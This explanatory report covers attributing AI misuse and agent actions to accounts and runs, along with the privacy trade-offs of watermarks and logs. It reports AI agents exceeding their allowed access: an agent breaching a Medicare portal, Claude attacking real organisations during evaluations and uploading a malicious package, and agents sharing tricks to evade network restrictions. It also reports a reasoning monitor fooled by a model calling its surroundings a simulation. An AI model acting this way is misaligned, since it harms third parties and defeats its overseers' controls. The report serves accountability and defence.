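- **Network addresses.** Anthropic compared the internet addresses and other infrastructure that the accounts used.
- **Prompts.** One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looked harmless, until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.
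- **Information from other companies.** In some cases, industry partners had seen the same operators on their own services.

A single shared feature is weak evidence that two accounts are related, because a provider has many pairs of accounts to compare. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some feature, about 500,000 unrelated pairs will share it. Requiring a second, independent feature that is just as rare would reduce the expected number to 0.5. But features are often not independent, since everyone who uses the same office network or reseller may share an address, a payment method and active hours.

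Anthropic learned more from request metadata than from the account names. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

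No watermark could have done this, because strings that resist 5,000 colluding accounts would need about 1.4 billion bits, even with the shortest code length known to be possible for large coalitions. By contrast, when a provider links accounts by their behavior, each extra account gives it more traffic to compare. If a watermark or a search identifies one account, the provider can look for others that behave like it.

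### What identity checks add

Even when a provider has linked several accounts, all of them may be in false names. A provider can ask users to prove who they are, and Anthropic began asking some of its users to do so in April 2026. A revised privacy policy took effect on 8 July. It covers free and paid consumer plans, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reported that an Anthropic engineer said the change applied only to "a small subset of users".

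Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine measures against abuse. Individuals need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, not a scan or digital version, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A company called Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, and may disclose verification data if the law requires it.

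A verified passport is far more useful to an investigator with a court order than a disposable email address. Identity checks also make new accounts more expensive for anyone who needs thousands of them. By February 2026, Anthropic had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that creators of fake accounts exploited most often.

But criminals can get around identity checks. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated built copies of other companies' verification pages. A victim who visited one would complete a real identity check while the group captured the documents and the verified session. If an account at an AI provider passed its check this way, the trace would lead to the victim. A thief who uses a company's stolen API key needs no identity check, because the company has already passed any that were required.

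### A warrant that began with a prompt

In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal search warrant for user data from OpenAI. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how US investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and some of the answers. Gizmodo noted that the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes.

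The investigators therefore had some text but no name. They used a warrant to request the names, addresses, payment data and other conversations linked to whichever account had entered one particular prompt and received two particular long answers. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, and the authorities arrested a suspect. The spreadsheet's contents were not public when Pfefferkorn wrote, so it is unclear whether they helped to identify the suspect or only added evidence.

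This is the closest public example of tracing an output to an account through stored conversations. It also shows that any chatbot output a suspect has shared can serve as a clue, even if the output is harmless.

Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, because investigators start with the data and look for a person. Pfefferkorn considers this one narrow enough that a false match was very unlikely. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who had searched Google for a particular street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. A warrant for a short, common prompt would have the same problem. Pfefferkorn asks what OpenAI would do if a prompt matched several accounts, how far back it can search, and how much work a search involves.

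Stanford CIS (2026), the internet law centre where Pfefferkorn works, contrasts this with an FBI warrant to xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. The FBI already knew who the suspect was and could specify the account, so nobody had to trace anything. The records supplied the suspect's prompts as evidence. This kind of request is easier, and it is the kind OpenAI's policy describes. Such requests were still rare in 2024. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of that year, about twice as many as in the first half.

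### Attacks that the provider noticed first

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by people using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they avoided notice at first by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and by splitting the attack into small technical tasks that each looked ordinary. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. Anthropic eventually detected the attackers because of this sustained activity.

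Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and gave information to the authorities. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful.

Unlike in the ChatGPT warrant case, Anthropic found the accounts first, and their records then led to the victims. This can help people who do not yet know they have been attacked, which no watermark could do. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report gives no evidence for this, so outsiders cannot check it. The report mentions no arrests.

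A month before it detected the espionage campaign, Anthropic had described an extortionist who also used Claude Code. The extortionist had at least 17 targets, according to *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign* (Constantinescu, 2025). People directed that attack much more closely than the espionage campaign, so the records contained more of their own instructions.

These records can reveal a lot about who is behind an account. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on Chinese-speaking hackers who had targeted about 50 organisations. It identified two of them as undergraduates in the school of computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at a security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. Despite this detail, the outcome Anthropic reported was a ban on the accounts and closer monitoring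 for related activity.

The same report describes a case much like the romance scam. A company ran more than 20 dating apps in which about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were Claude posing as a real person. Users paid to keep chatting, and Claude sent about 2.36 million messages over two weeks. The company also hired real people to handle video calls, which made the Claude profiles more convincing.

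A search for one victim's messages might have found the right account, but nothing in the conversation would have shown the fraud. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. The deception became clear only from the wider operation, which included software that hid parts of the apps while Apple and Google were reviewing them. Anthropic banned a large set of throwaway accounts and the accounts of employees at the company behind the apps, and passed information to Apple, Google and other AI companies.

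### Fake accounts by the thousand

The largest networks Anthropic has described belonged to other AI companies. After reporting three campaigns in February 2026, Anthropic found more and listed them in its September report. The table shows five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
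| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not stated |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's network sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or on average about one request per account every 100 seconds. It used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that made the traffic seem to come from people's homes, all of which make accounts harder to link. When Anthropic banned the first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to the second.

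Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access from the same resellers. Linking accounts by payment or network address may therefore identify the reseller rather than its customers. In February, Anthropic described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An investigator has to examine the content of each request to tell the two kinds apart.

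According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model. One of those customers, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic's records would attribute that request to a fraudulent account. The request had passed from the customer, who had never knowingly used Claude, through Moonshot and then a reseller to that account.

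These findings come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic expresses high confidence in the findings but has not published the records others would need to check them. When TechInformed reported the February accusations, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded.

### Attackers outside the records

All these investigations depended on a provider that had the records and wanted to stop the misuse. Attackers increasingly have alternatives to such providers. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the low cost of these attacks to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

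Anyone can download an open model. Someone who runs it on their own computer has no account with a provider, and no company records the answers. Watermarks don't solve this, because the user controls the software that would add them. If an attacker rents the model from a hosting company, that company may have useful records. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open models are approaching the hacking abilities of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so an attacker who avoids the monitored services gives up less capability than before. Underground markets also sell custom models and versions of existing ones with safeguards disabled.

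When access is illegally resold, the provider's records name someone other than the actual user. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that the requests would blend into the key owners' normal traffic. Anthropic still connected the campaign to one person, so stolen keys do not always prevent tracing.

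Investigators can also look for evidence outside the AI system. The NCSC considers the new hacking tools easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier. An attack still needs servers, and an extortionist still needs a way to receive money. This evidence can lead to a person even if no one knows which model was involved.

### Does tracing deter misuse?

No published study seems to have measured whether the risk of being traced deters people from misusing AI. Providers report only the cases they found, so their reports can't show how many people were deterred or how many escaped notice.

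The distillation campaigns are a discouraging example. By February 2026, Anthropic had counted over 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek and 3.4 million from Moonshot, and it named both companies publicly. In July, it counted over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks, and Moonshot's total for May to July was over 23 million. The periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at recognising the traffic, so the figures don't prove that the campaigns grew. But naming the companies and banning accounts didn't end them. Most penalties that a US provider could impose wouldn't reach either company, and an individual who expected a visit from the police might behave differently.

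A fall in misuse at one provider would not prove deterrence either, because the people responsible may have gone elsewhere. When safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model frustrated Zhipu's attempts to copy its hacking skills, Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model. A study of deterrence would have to follow such moves across providers and to open models that keep no records.

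## Can an action be traced to a particular agent run?

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. An action like this reaches the victim as a series of web requests, each little more than an address and some instructions for the server, so there is no message to test for a watermark or compare with stored answers. The same is true when an agent logs in with somebody else's password or makes a purchase.

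An account name is also less informative when agents are involved. One run can start others to handle parts of its task, and the runs can pass text to each other. In the experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 took part in the attack. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so naming the company did not show which runs had done what.

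### An identity for each run

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) argues for giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier. The paper uses "instance" to mean a particular system in use, which for an agent amounts to one run. If a client complains about an instance, or an outsider hijacks it, an investigator needs to know which instance was involved, and the account name does not show this.

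*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these identifiers to the process IDs that an operating system gives to running programs. A process ID lets an administrator stop one program without shutting down the computer. Similarly, a provider could stop a harmful run without stopping the account's other runs.

An identifier proves little by itself, because another program could copy it. Proposals therefore combine it with digital signatures and records. A complete chain would work like this:

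1. **Run identifier.** When a run starts, the provider gives it a unique number and records which account started it and for what task.
2. **Delegation.** The customer signs a statement that says what the run may do and when the permission expires. If the run starts another run, it signs a further statement that passes on some of its permissions. The second run then holds a series of statements leading back to the customer.
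3. **Signed requests.** When the run contacts a website, the company operating it signs the request with a private key. The website checks the signature with the matching public key, which the company has published. The signature covers the website's address and the time, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere or much later.
4. **Run log.** The company records every tool call with the run's number, the time and the number of the run that started it.

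In the example at the start, the log records agent B's call to an outside service but not agent A's part in it. The delegation statements and the log together would show both.

Some of these parts are already in use. Many online services issue OAuth tokens, which let a program act for a user without the user's password, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that tokens and API keys could help attribute incidents. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard for signing web requests in 2024. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began using it in 2025, but its signature identifies the product, not the run or the user. NIST began work on standards for agent identity in early 2026.

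Tracing across the whole chain is much less developed. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described work on agent identities, instance identifiers and user permissions as early-stage, and said it was too soon to tell whether they would be practical at scale.

### Following one request back to a customer

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a clinic's website receives a request that downloads its patients' appointments. If the agent behind it has a complete chain of identity, the investigation is fairly simple:

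1. The clinic's technician finds the request in the server's log and checks the signature. It belongs to a company that hosts AI agents.
2. The hosting company looks up the request in its own log and finds the run that sent it. A second run had started that one and told it to collect appointment data.
3. The record of the second run leads to an account, which belongs to a marketing firm.
4. The police obtain a court order, and the hosting company gives them the firm's name and payment details.

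The delegation statement shows what the firm authorised its agent to do, which the account name can't show. If the firm had allowed the agent to read only public pages, the agent exceeded its permission, and the firm may not have intended the download. If the firm had authorised the agent to collect patient data, the firm appears more responsible for the download.

The table shows what happens when part of the chain is missing.

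| Situation | What the clinic finds | Where the trace stops |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not identify itself | A network address and the time | At the server that sent the request, unless a provider searches its own logs |
| The agent sends requests through another website | That website's address | At the website in between, unless it keeps records |
| The agent uses stolen credentials | The name of the person or company they belong to | At the theft, unless login records show where the thief connected from |
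| The agent runs on an open model on the attacker's computer | A network address, and perhaps signs of which model it was | At the internet or hosting company, because no AI provider has a log |

The clinic could refuse requests that lack a signature, but that would also block its patients' browsers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a service could require identifiers if it expects only agents, but that this is harder if it also has other visitors. Ordinary programs have no such identifiers, and extending the system to all software could be infeasible. An agent can therefore avoid identification by posing as an ordinary program.

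Sometimes investigators can't identify either the model or its operator. *Incident Investigations*, a list of agent activity compiled by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, includes a case from October 2026 in which agents seemed to be searching historical newspapers through a third-party website. The entry lists the model and operator as unknown. Another entry lists models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families, but a model's name doesn't show who was running it.

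### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

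OpenAI discovered this itself in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

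The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had identified the run by day 54, so better tracing could not have shortened the remaining 38 days.

The trace also led to OpenAI rather than a customer, so checking customers' identities would have made no difference. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation.

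Identifying the run did not establish what the agent had done. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code from the portal directed visitors to a part of the site that needed no login, so the agent may have gone only where the site sent it. But OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file there, which suggests it did more. The agent's log could show exactly which requests it sent, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released the log when Martin wrote in late September.

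### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found. Anthropic had been testing Claude models on exercises that involve breaking into a fictional computer system and retrieving hidden information. The instructions said there was no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations.

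Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

One incident shows how a trace from the victim's side could have failed. Claude Mythos 5 used a free email address to register an account with PyPI, a public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An investigator there who looked up the login would have found the company's own credentials, and tracing the package would have led only to a PyPI account with a throwaway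 email address. But Anthropic's transcript contained the whole sequence.

The first search was fast but incomplete. The AI agents used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from exercises that also had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it came across these in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so this run had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

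Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged those with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first stage matters because what another model writes can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Searching for network addresses avoids this problem because it depends on what the run contacted, not on how the model explained it.

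Investigators at both companies traced the runs to the victims, who had not raised the alarm. Signed requests might have helped the victims, since anyone who checked the server logs could have seen the developer's name. But Anthropic believed its test machines had no internet access, so it had no reason to sign web requests.

### What outsiders could work out

Outside researchers have traced some agent activity to OpenAI without access to the company's logs. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that visits web addresses and reports what it finds. Agents had used the service to get around restrictions on their internet access. A website they reached this way would have received the requests from the service, not from OpenAI.

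The records included attempts to hack three providers of public data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues linked two of the attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the agents had the same targets and used similar tactics at around the same time. They made no such link for the third target, a university library. OpenAI told Martin that much of the activity in the report overlapped with cases it was already investigating, which supports the attribution to the company. Identifying which run sent each request would require OpenAI's logs.

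Researchers had first found that group of agents on an old German wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their self-identification is weak evidence, because anyone can type a company's name, and some of the agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators. The timing is more persuasive, because network addresses connected with OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, apart from brief activity in early July. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

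The posts then helped people find more agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to an AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. An online group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. This kind of search works only while agents write in a recognisable way, and it can mistake one group of agents for another that uses the same model.

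### Do text watermarks help?

If OpenAI had watermarked its internal agents' text, anyone with the detector could have tested whether the wiki posts came from its models. Many posts were probably too short to test alone, but an investigator could have combined the evidence from thousands of them.

A tool call leaves much less room for an identifier. It is usually just the tool's name and a few details, such as a date or a web address, in a fixed format. Even at the 0.72 bits of entropy per token assumed earlier for chatbot prose, a 30-token call would contain only about 22 bits, too few for a 30-bit account number. The real figure is probably lower, because the task determines most of the call. The website also receives only the resulting request, which may not contain all the words the model wrote. The provider's log has the full call, but it also has the run's number, which already identifies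 the source.

Watermarking may also change what an agent does. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of choosing the right tool and a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one. In the two-draw contest described earlier, the outcome depends on how the key scores the two options:

- If both options get the same score, the chance of choosing the right tool stays at 90%.
- If the right tool scores higher, the model misses it only when both draws pick the wrong one, so the chance rises to 99%.
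- If the wrong tool scores higher, both draws have to pick the right one, so the chance falls to 81%.

The average over many keys is still 90%, but a provider may use one key for a long time, and the few tokens before a tool's name are often the same across calls. That key could then bias the agent towards the wrong tool in run after run.

Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* (September 2026) reports a test of SynthID-Text watermarking on six models, using the setting that preserves the output distribution. The watermark changed how often the models made correct tool calls. It also weakened their refusals under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The size of the effect depended on the model and the watermarking key.

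Lasso compared each marked run with an unmarked run of the same task, because an overall score can hide changes. If a watermark spoils five tool calls out of 100 and corrects five others, the score stays the same although ten calls have changed. Some changes would occur anyway, since models choose words partly at random. But on some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems. Its results give providers a reason to test their own keys on tool calls, or to leave tool calls unmarked, which would reduce traceability only slightly.

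### Who is named when agents combine their work?

Suppose three agents each research part of a report and a fourth combines their findings. If the fourth agent rewrites everything, the text carries that agent's watermark. A run number in that watermark would identify the fourth run, even if a harmful passage originated with the first. If the fourth agent pastes the passages unchanged, those that are long enough may still carry their original watermarks. A fingerprinting code wouldn't reliably trace the harmful passage to its source, since it may identify a different contributor.

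None of this matters if the investigator only wants to identify the account and all four agents share it. If the agents belong to different customers, each provider's log may cover only part of the work. Investigators would then need the signed delegation statements to connect one provider's runs with another's.

Logs can show more than a watermark can if they record what each agent read as well as what it did. On 20 June, an agent posted a trick on the German wiki for getting around OpenAI's network restrictions. Fourteen minutes later, another agent said it had used the trick successfully. A complete log would identify both the run that supplied the method and the run that used it to break the restriction.

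With a larger group, a list of the agents that could have influenced an action quickly becomes too long to be useful. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sent an average of about 58 messages each. An agent that had read the whole message board could have been influenced by more than 1,000 others, most of which may have had no effect on what it did next.

An investigator could try to find out which messages mattered by running the model again without one agent's message and checking whether another agent still took the harmful action. If the action occurred in 80 of 100 runs with the message and only 10 of 100 without it, the message was probably an important cause. Anthropic used a similar method in its own investigation, restarting models partway through a transcript after editing the evidence they saw. When it added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much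 less often.

This test fails if two agents posted the same trick. Removing either message alone would change nothing, because the other would still be there, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that neither had contributed. The investigator would have to remove both at once, and even 58 messages can be paired in 1,653 ways. Such work is expensive at scale. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 on API credits investigating the Hugging Face incident.

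## What does traceability cost in privacy, and can that cost be limited?

The logs that let a provider trace a scam message or an agent's break-in also contain millions of conversations that harmed nobody. Customers lose privacy even if no one ever investigates them, though the records stay inside the company unless someone steals them or a court orders their release. Hiding an account number in the generated text creates a second privacy risk, because the number stays with the text wherever it is copied. Anyone who can read the number and look up the account, or force someone else to, can identify an anonymous author.

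Traceability can expose people who publish anonymously. A civil servant, for example, might blog anonymously about corruption in a ministry and use a chatbot to translate the posts into English. Because the chatbot chooses every word of the translation, a watermark in each post could encode the civil servant's account number. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, describes the same problem with pictures. If a user posts a watermarked picture on an anonymous social media account, anyone with access to the detector can link that account to the user's identity.

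### What does a mark add to the provider's records?

If the provider keeps every chat, the ministry can already find the blogger by getting a court order and giving the provider a copy of a post. A mark would make the search quicker. It would also work after the provider had deleted the chats, because the number in a year-old post leads to the account as long as the provider has a list of its customers.

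A mark can also make an otherwise useless record useful. Microsoft's Paint generates some pictures on the user's own computer, so a search for the picture on Microsoft's servers might find nothing. But Li discovered that the number in the pixels comes from the server that checked the prompt. That number could lead back to the request if Microsoft keeps a record of it. Office Watch warned people who share such pictures anonymously or give them to clients.

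Searching an archive requires the provider's cooperation for every text, but an outsider with the key to a mark could scan a whole platform without the provider's help. Even without the list of customers, they could see that the blog and a dating profile carry the same number. If the blogger had ever published a marked text under a real name, that would identify the author of all the other texts with that number.

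A numbered mark intrudes less than an archive of prompts, drafts and private conversations in one respect, because it reveals nothing about text that its author never shares. A provider that numbered its text and deleted chats within days might therefore protect its customers better than one that used no numbers and kept every chat. But providers also keep chats to look for misuse, so a numbered mark would probably add to those records rather than replace them.

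A watermark that encodes an account number may expose ordinary users more than the people investigators want to find. A scammer who expects to be traced can reword messages with a second model, and many scam messages are too short to hold an account number. A blogger who doesn't know about the watermark is easier to trace because they publish long posts unchanged.

Anonymous authors have less privacy to lose than they used to, though. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. The models identify people from their other writing, so they do much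 worse with people who have published little. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all.

A mark would therefore matter most to someone like the civil servant, who may have published nothing else. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI partly protects its author from being recognised by style, but if the AI's version carried an account number, that number would identify the author.

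### The dots on printed pages

For decades, many colour laser printers have also made their output traceable by printing a pattern of tiny yellow dots, almost invisible to the naked eye, repeated across every page. In 2005, researchers led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, decoded the pattern from one line of Xerox printers by comparing test pages that supporters had sent in. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the pattern contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

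Central banks wanted tracking dots in printers because they feared that cheap colour printing would lead to widespread forgery of banknotes. *Tracking dots in printers* (ohuiginn, 2016) reconstructs the history from US Federal Reserve and European Union documents. Manufacturers agreed to a "voluntary arrangement", which seems to have begun in 1993. Police scanned a suspect page, a program called BITMAP identified the manufacturer, and the manufacturer identified the machine free of charge. By 1998, 23 countries were receiving the program from Japan.

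The public learned about printer tracking dots only in 2004, when Dutch police used them to look for counterfeiters and PC World reported on the system. A US Secret Service specialist told the magazine that investigators obtained information from the dots only in criminal cases. EFF, which cited this statement in its request for government records, pointed out that no law required the government to keep to that limit.

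The system spread beyond banknotes. According to ohuiginn, by 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. Some of those documents may have been forged permits or identity papers, so the requests don't show that police used the dots for political purposes. Europol staff also helped train Russian police to use the system.

The best-known case involving printer tracking dots is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2017, the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who had leaked a secret report to the news site The Intercept. The FBI's affidavit relied on ordinary records, which showed that six people had printed the report and that Winner was the only one of them who had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. Many people assumed the dots had identified her because the site published a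 scan that still contained them. A mark may add little where an organisation logs everything, but the dots would have mattered more if Winner had used a printer that kept no log.

### Sources, journalists and people who need help with writing

The main current objection is that traceability could expose people who depend on anonymity for their safety. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), retells a fictional scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker's editing software attaches her account details to the Content Credentials of every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in a menu she has never opened. When she sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, her name goes with it.

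Her name is in the file's metadata, so if she knew it was there, she might be able to remove it by converting the file. It is harder to protect a human rights organisation that leaves its name off footage of war crimes, because the credentials still show which software it used. If the organisation's public archive shows the same software, and few other groups in the region use it, the footage could be traced to the organisation. Techdirt also describes a risk to readers, since checking a picture's credentials may send a request to an outside server, which can record who checked it, when and from where.

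WITNESS wants to keep these systems, but with legal and technical safeguards put in place while they are still taking shape. Its *Trustworthy by Design*, which describes the launch of the report containing seven scenarios, quotes one of the report's presenters calling provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust".

EFF's lawyer Lee Tien objected to the printer dots because they make it easier for governments to find dissenters. His example was Soviet samizdat, the banned texts that dissidents copied and passed around by hand. People who fear being found may also write less. With AI text, the burden would fall partly on people who need help to write at all, such as the non-native English speakers and some disabled people Masnick mentions. The civil servant could avoid the mark by giving up the translation, but would then lose the foreign readers.

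None of this measures how many people would stop writing. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, report that Anthropic's watermark led to accusations of surveillance, although it identifies nobody. They argue that this distrust defeats the watermark's purpose, because users who feel watched paraphrase their text and remove the mark.

### Is a hidden number personal data?

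The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. This can include a number that means nothing to most people who see it. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's dynamic IP address was personal data for a website if the website had legal means of getting the visitor's name from the internet provider. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court accepted that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the code list but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

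The account number in the blogger's post would therefore be personal data for the chatbot's provider. It would probably also be personal data for a police force that could read the number and legally demand the name, but probably not for an ordinary reader, who can't detect the number.

The provider would then need a legal reason to embed the number, and would have to tell customers about it and limit how long it kept the link. The AI Act would not be that reason, because the mark it requires doesn't have to identify anyone. A provider could argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but it would have to weigh that against its customers' privacy.

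The GDPR also restricts using personal data for new purposes, the problem that the printer dots illustrate. But EU countries can make exceptions by law for criminal investigations, so the GDPR would not limit a tracing system to the crimes that first justified it.

### What victims gain

People harmed by a scam have an interest in finding out who did it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing else can replace attribution when an agent commits fraud or breaks a contract. Monitoring may show exactly what an anonymous agent did, a bad reputation may warn others, and safeguards may stop some of the harm, but a victim who wants compensation still needs someone to sue.

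The argument supports tracing in general, but not necessarily marking everyone's text, since payment records may already lead to a scammer. He and his colleagues also acknowledge that the person a trace identifies may be a front for someone else. Their argument concerns actions with legal consequences, whereas a numbered mark would also cover every poem, joke and political pamphlet.

Supporters of tracing can reply that looking for one suspect intrudes less than monitoring everyone. They are right about reading, since an investigator who has a harmful text can identify the account from the number in it without anyone reading other customers' chats. But the provider has to put numbers in everyone's text beforehand, including the blogger's, and tracing improves privacy only if the provider monitors less as a result. Anthropic found its espionage case by monitoring, before any victim had a text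 to trace, so a provider would be reluctant to stop monitoring.

### Marks that cannot name anyone

The simplest way to limit the loss of privacy is to leave the number out of the mark, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but a trace then depends on the provider's records. Even without the number, the mark reveals that a text's author probably used AI, which the author may have wanted to keep private. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that customers can't turn Claude's mark off.

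Han and Hashimoto designed a mark that hides even this, while still showing how common AI text is in a large collection. It resembles a survey method for sensitive questions, in which people randomise their answers so that no single answer gives them away. It works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and a secret key assigns the whole answer a colour, green or red, with equal probability.
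2. If the answer is green, the software returns it.
3. If it is red, the software returns it with a probability of 37% and otherwise starts again with a new answer.

About 73% of marked texts end up green, compared with 50% of other texts. If a teacher believes that half of a class used AI, a green essay raises the chance that its author used it from 50% to only 59%, and a red essay lowers it to 35%. But if 57% of 2,000 essays are green, the teacher can estimate that about 30% of them are marked. In Han and Hashimoto's tests on 2,000 web texts, such estimates were usually within about seven percentage points of the true share.

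The software has to generate about 1.5 answers for each one it returns. The colour also depends on the exact words, so changing one word can turn green into red. The protection applies to each text separately, so a blogger who published 200 marked posts would have about 146 green ones instead of about 100, which is far too many to be chance. That would reveal the blogger's use of AI, but not their identity. Han and Hashimoto tested the mark on four open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and no large provider has announced that it uses it.

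### Keys that read only some texts

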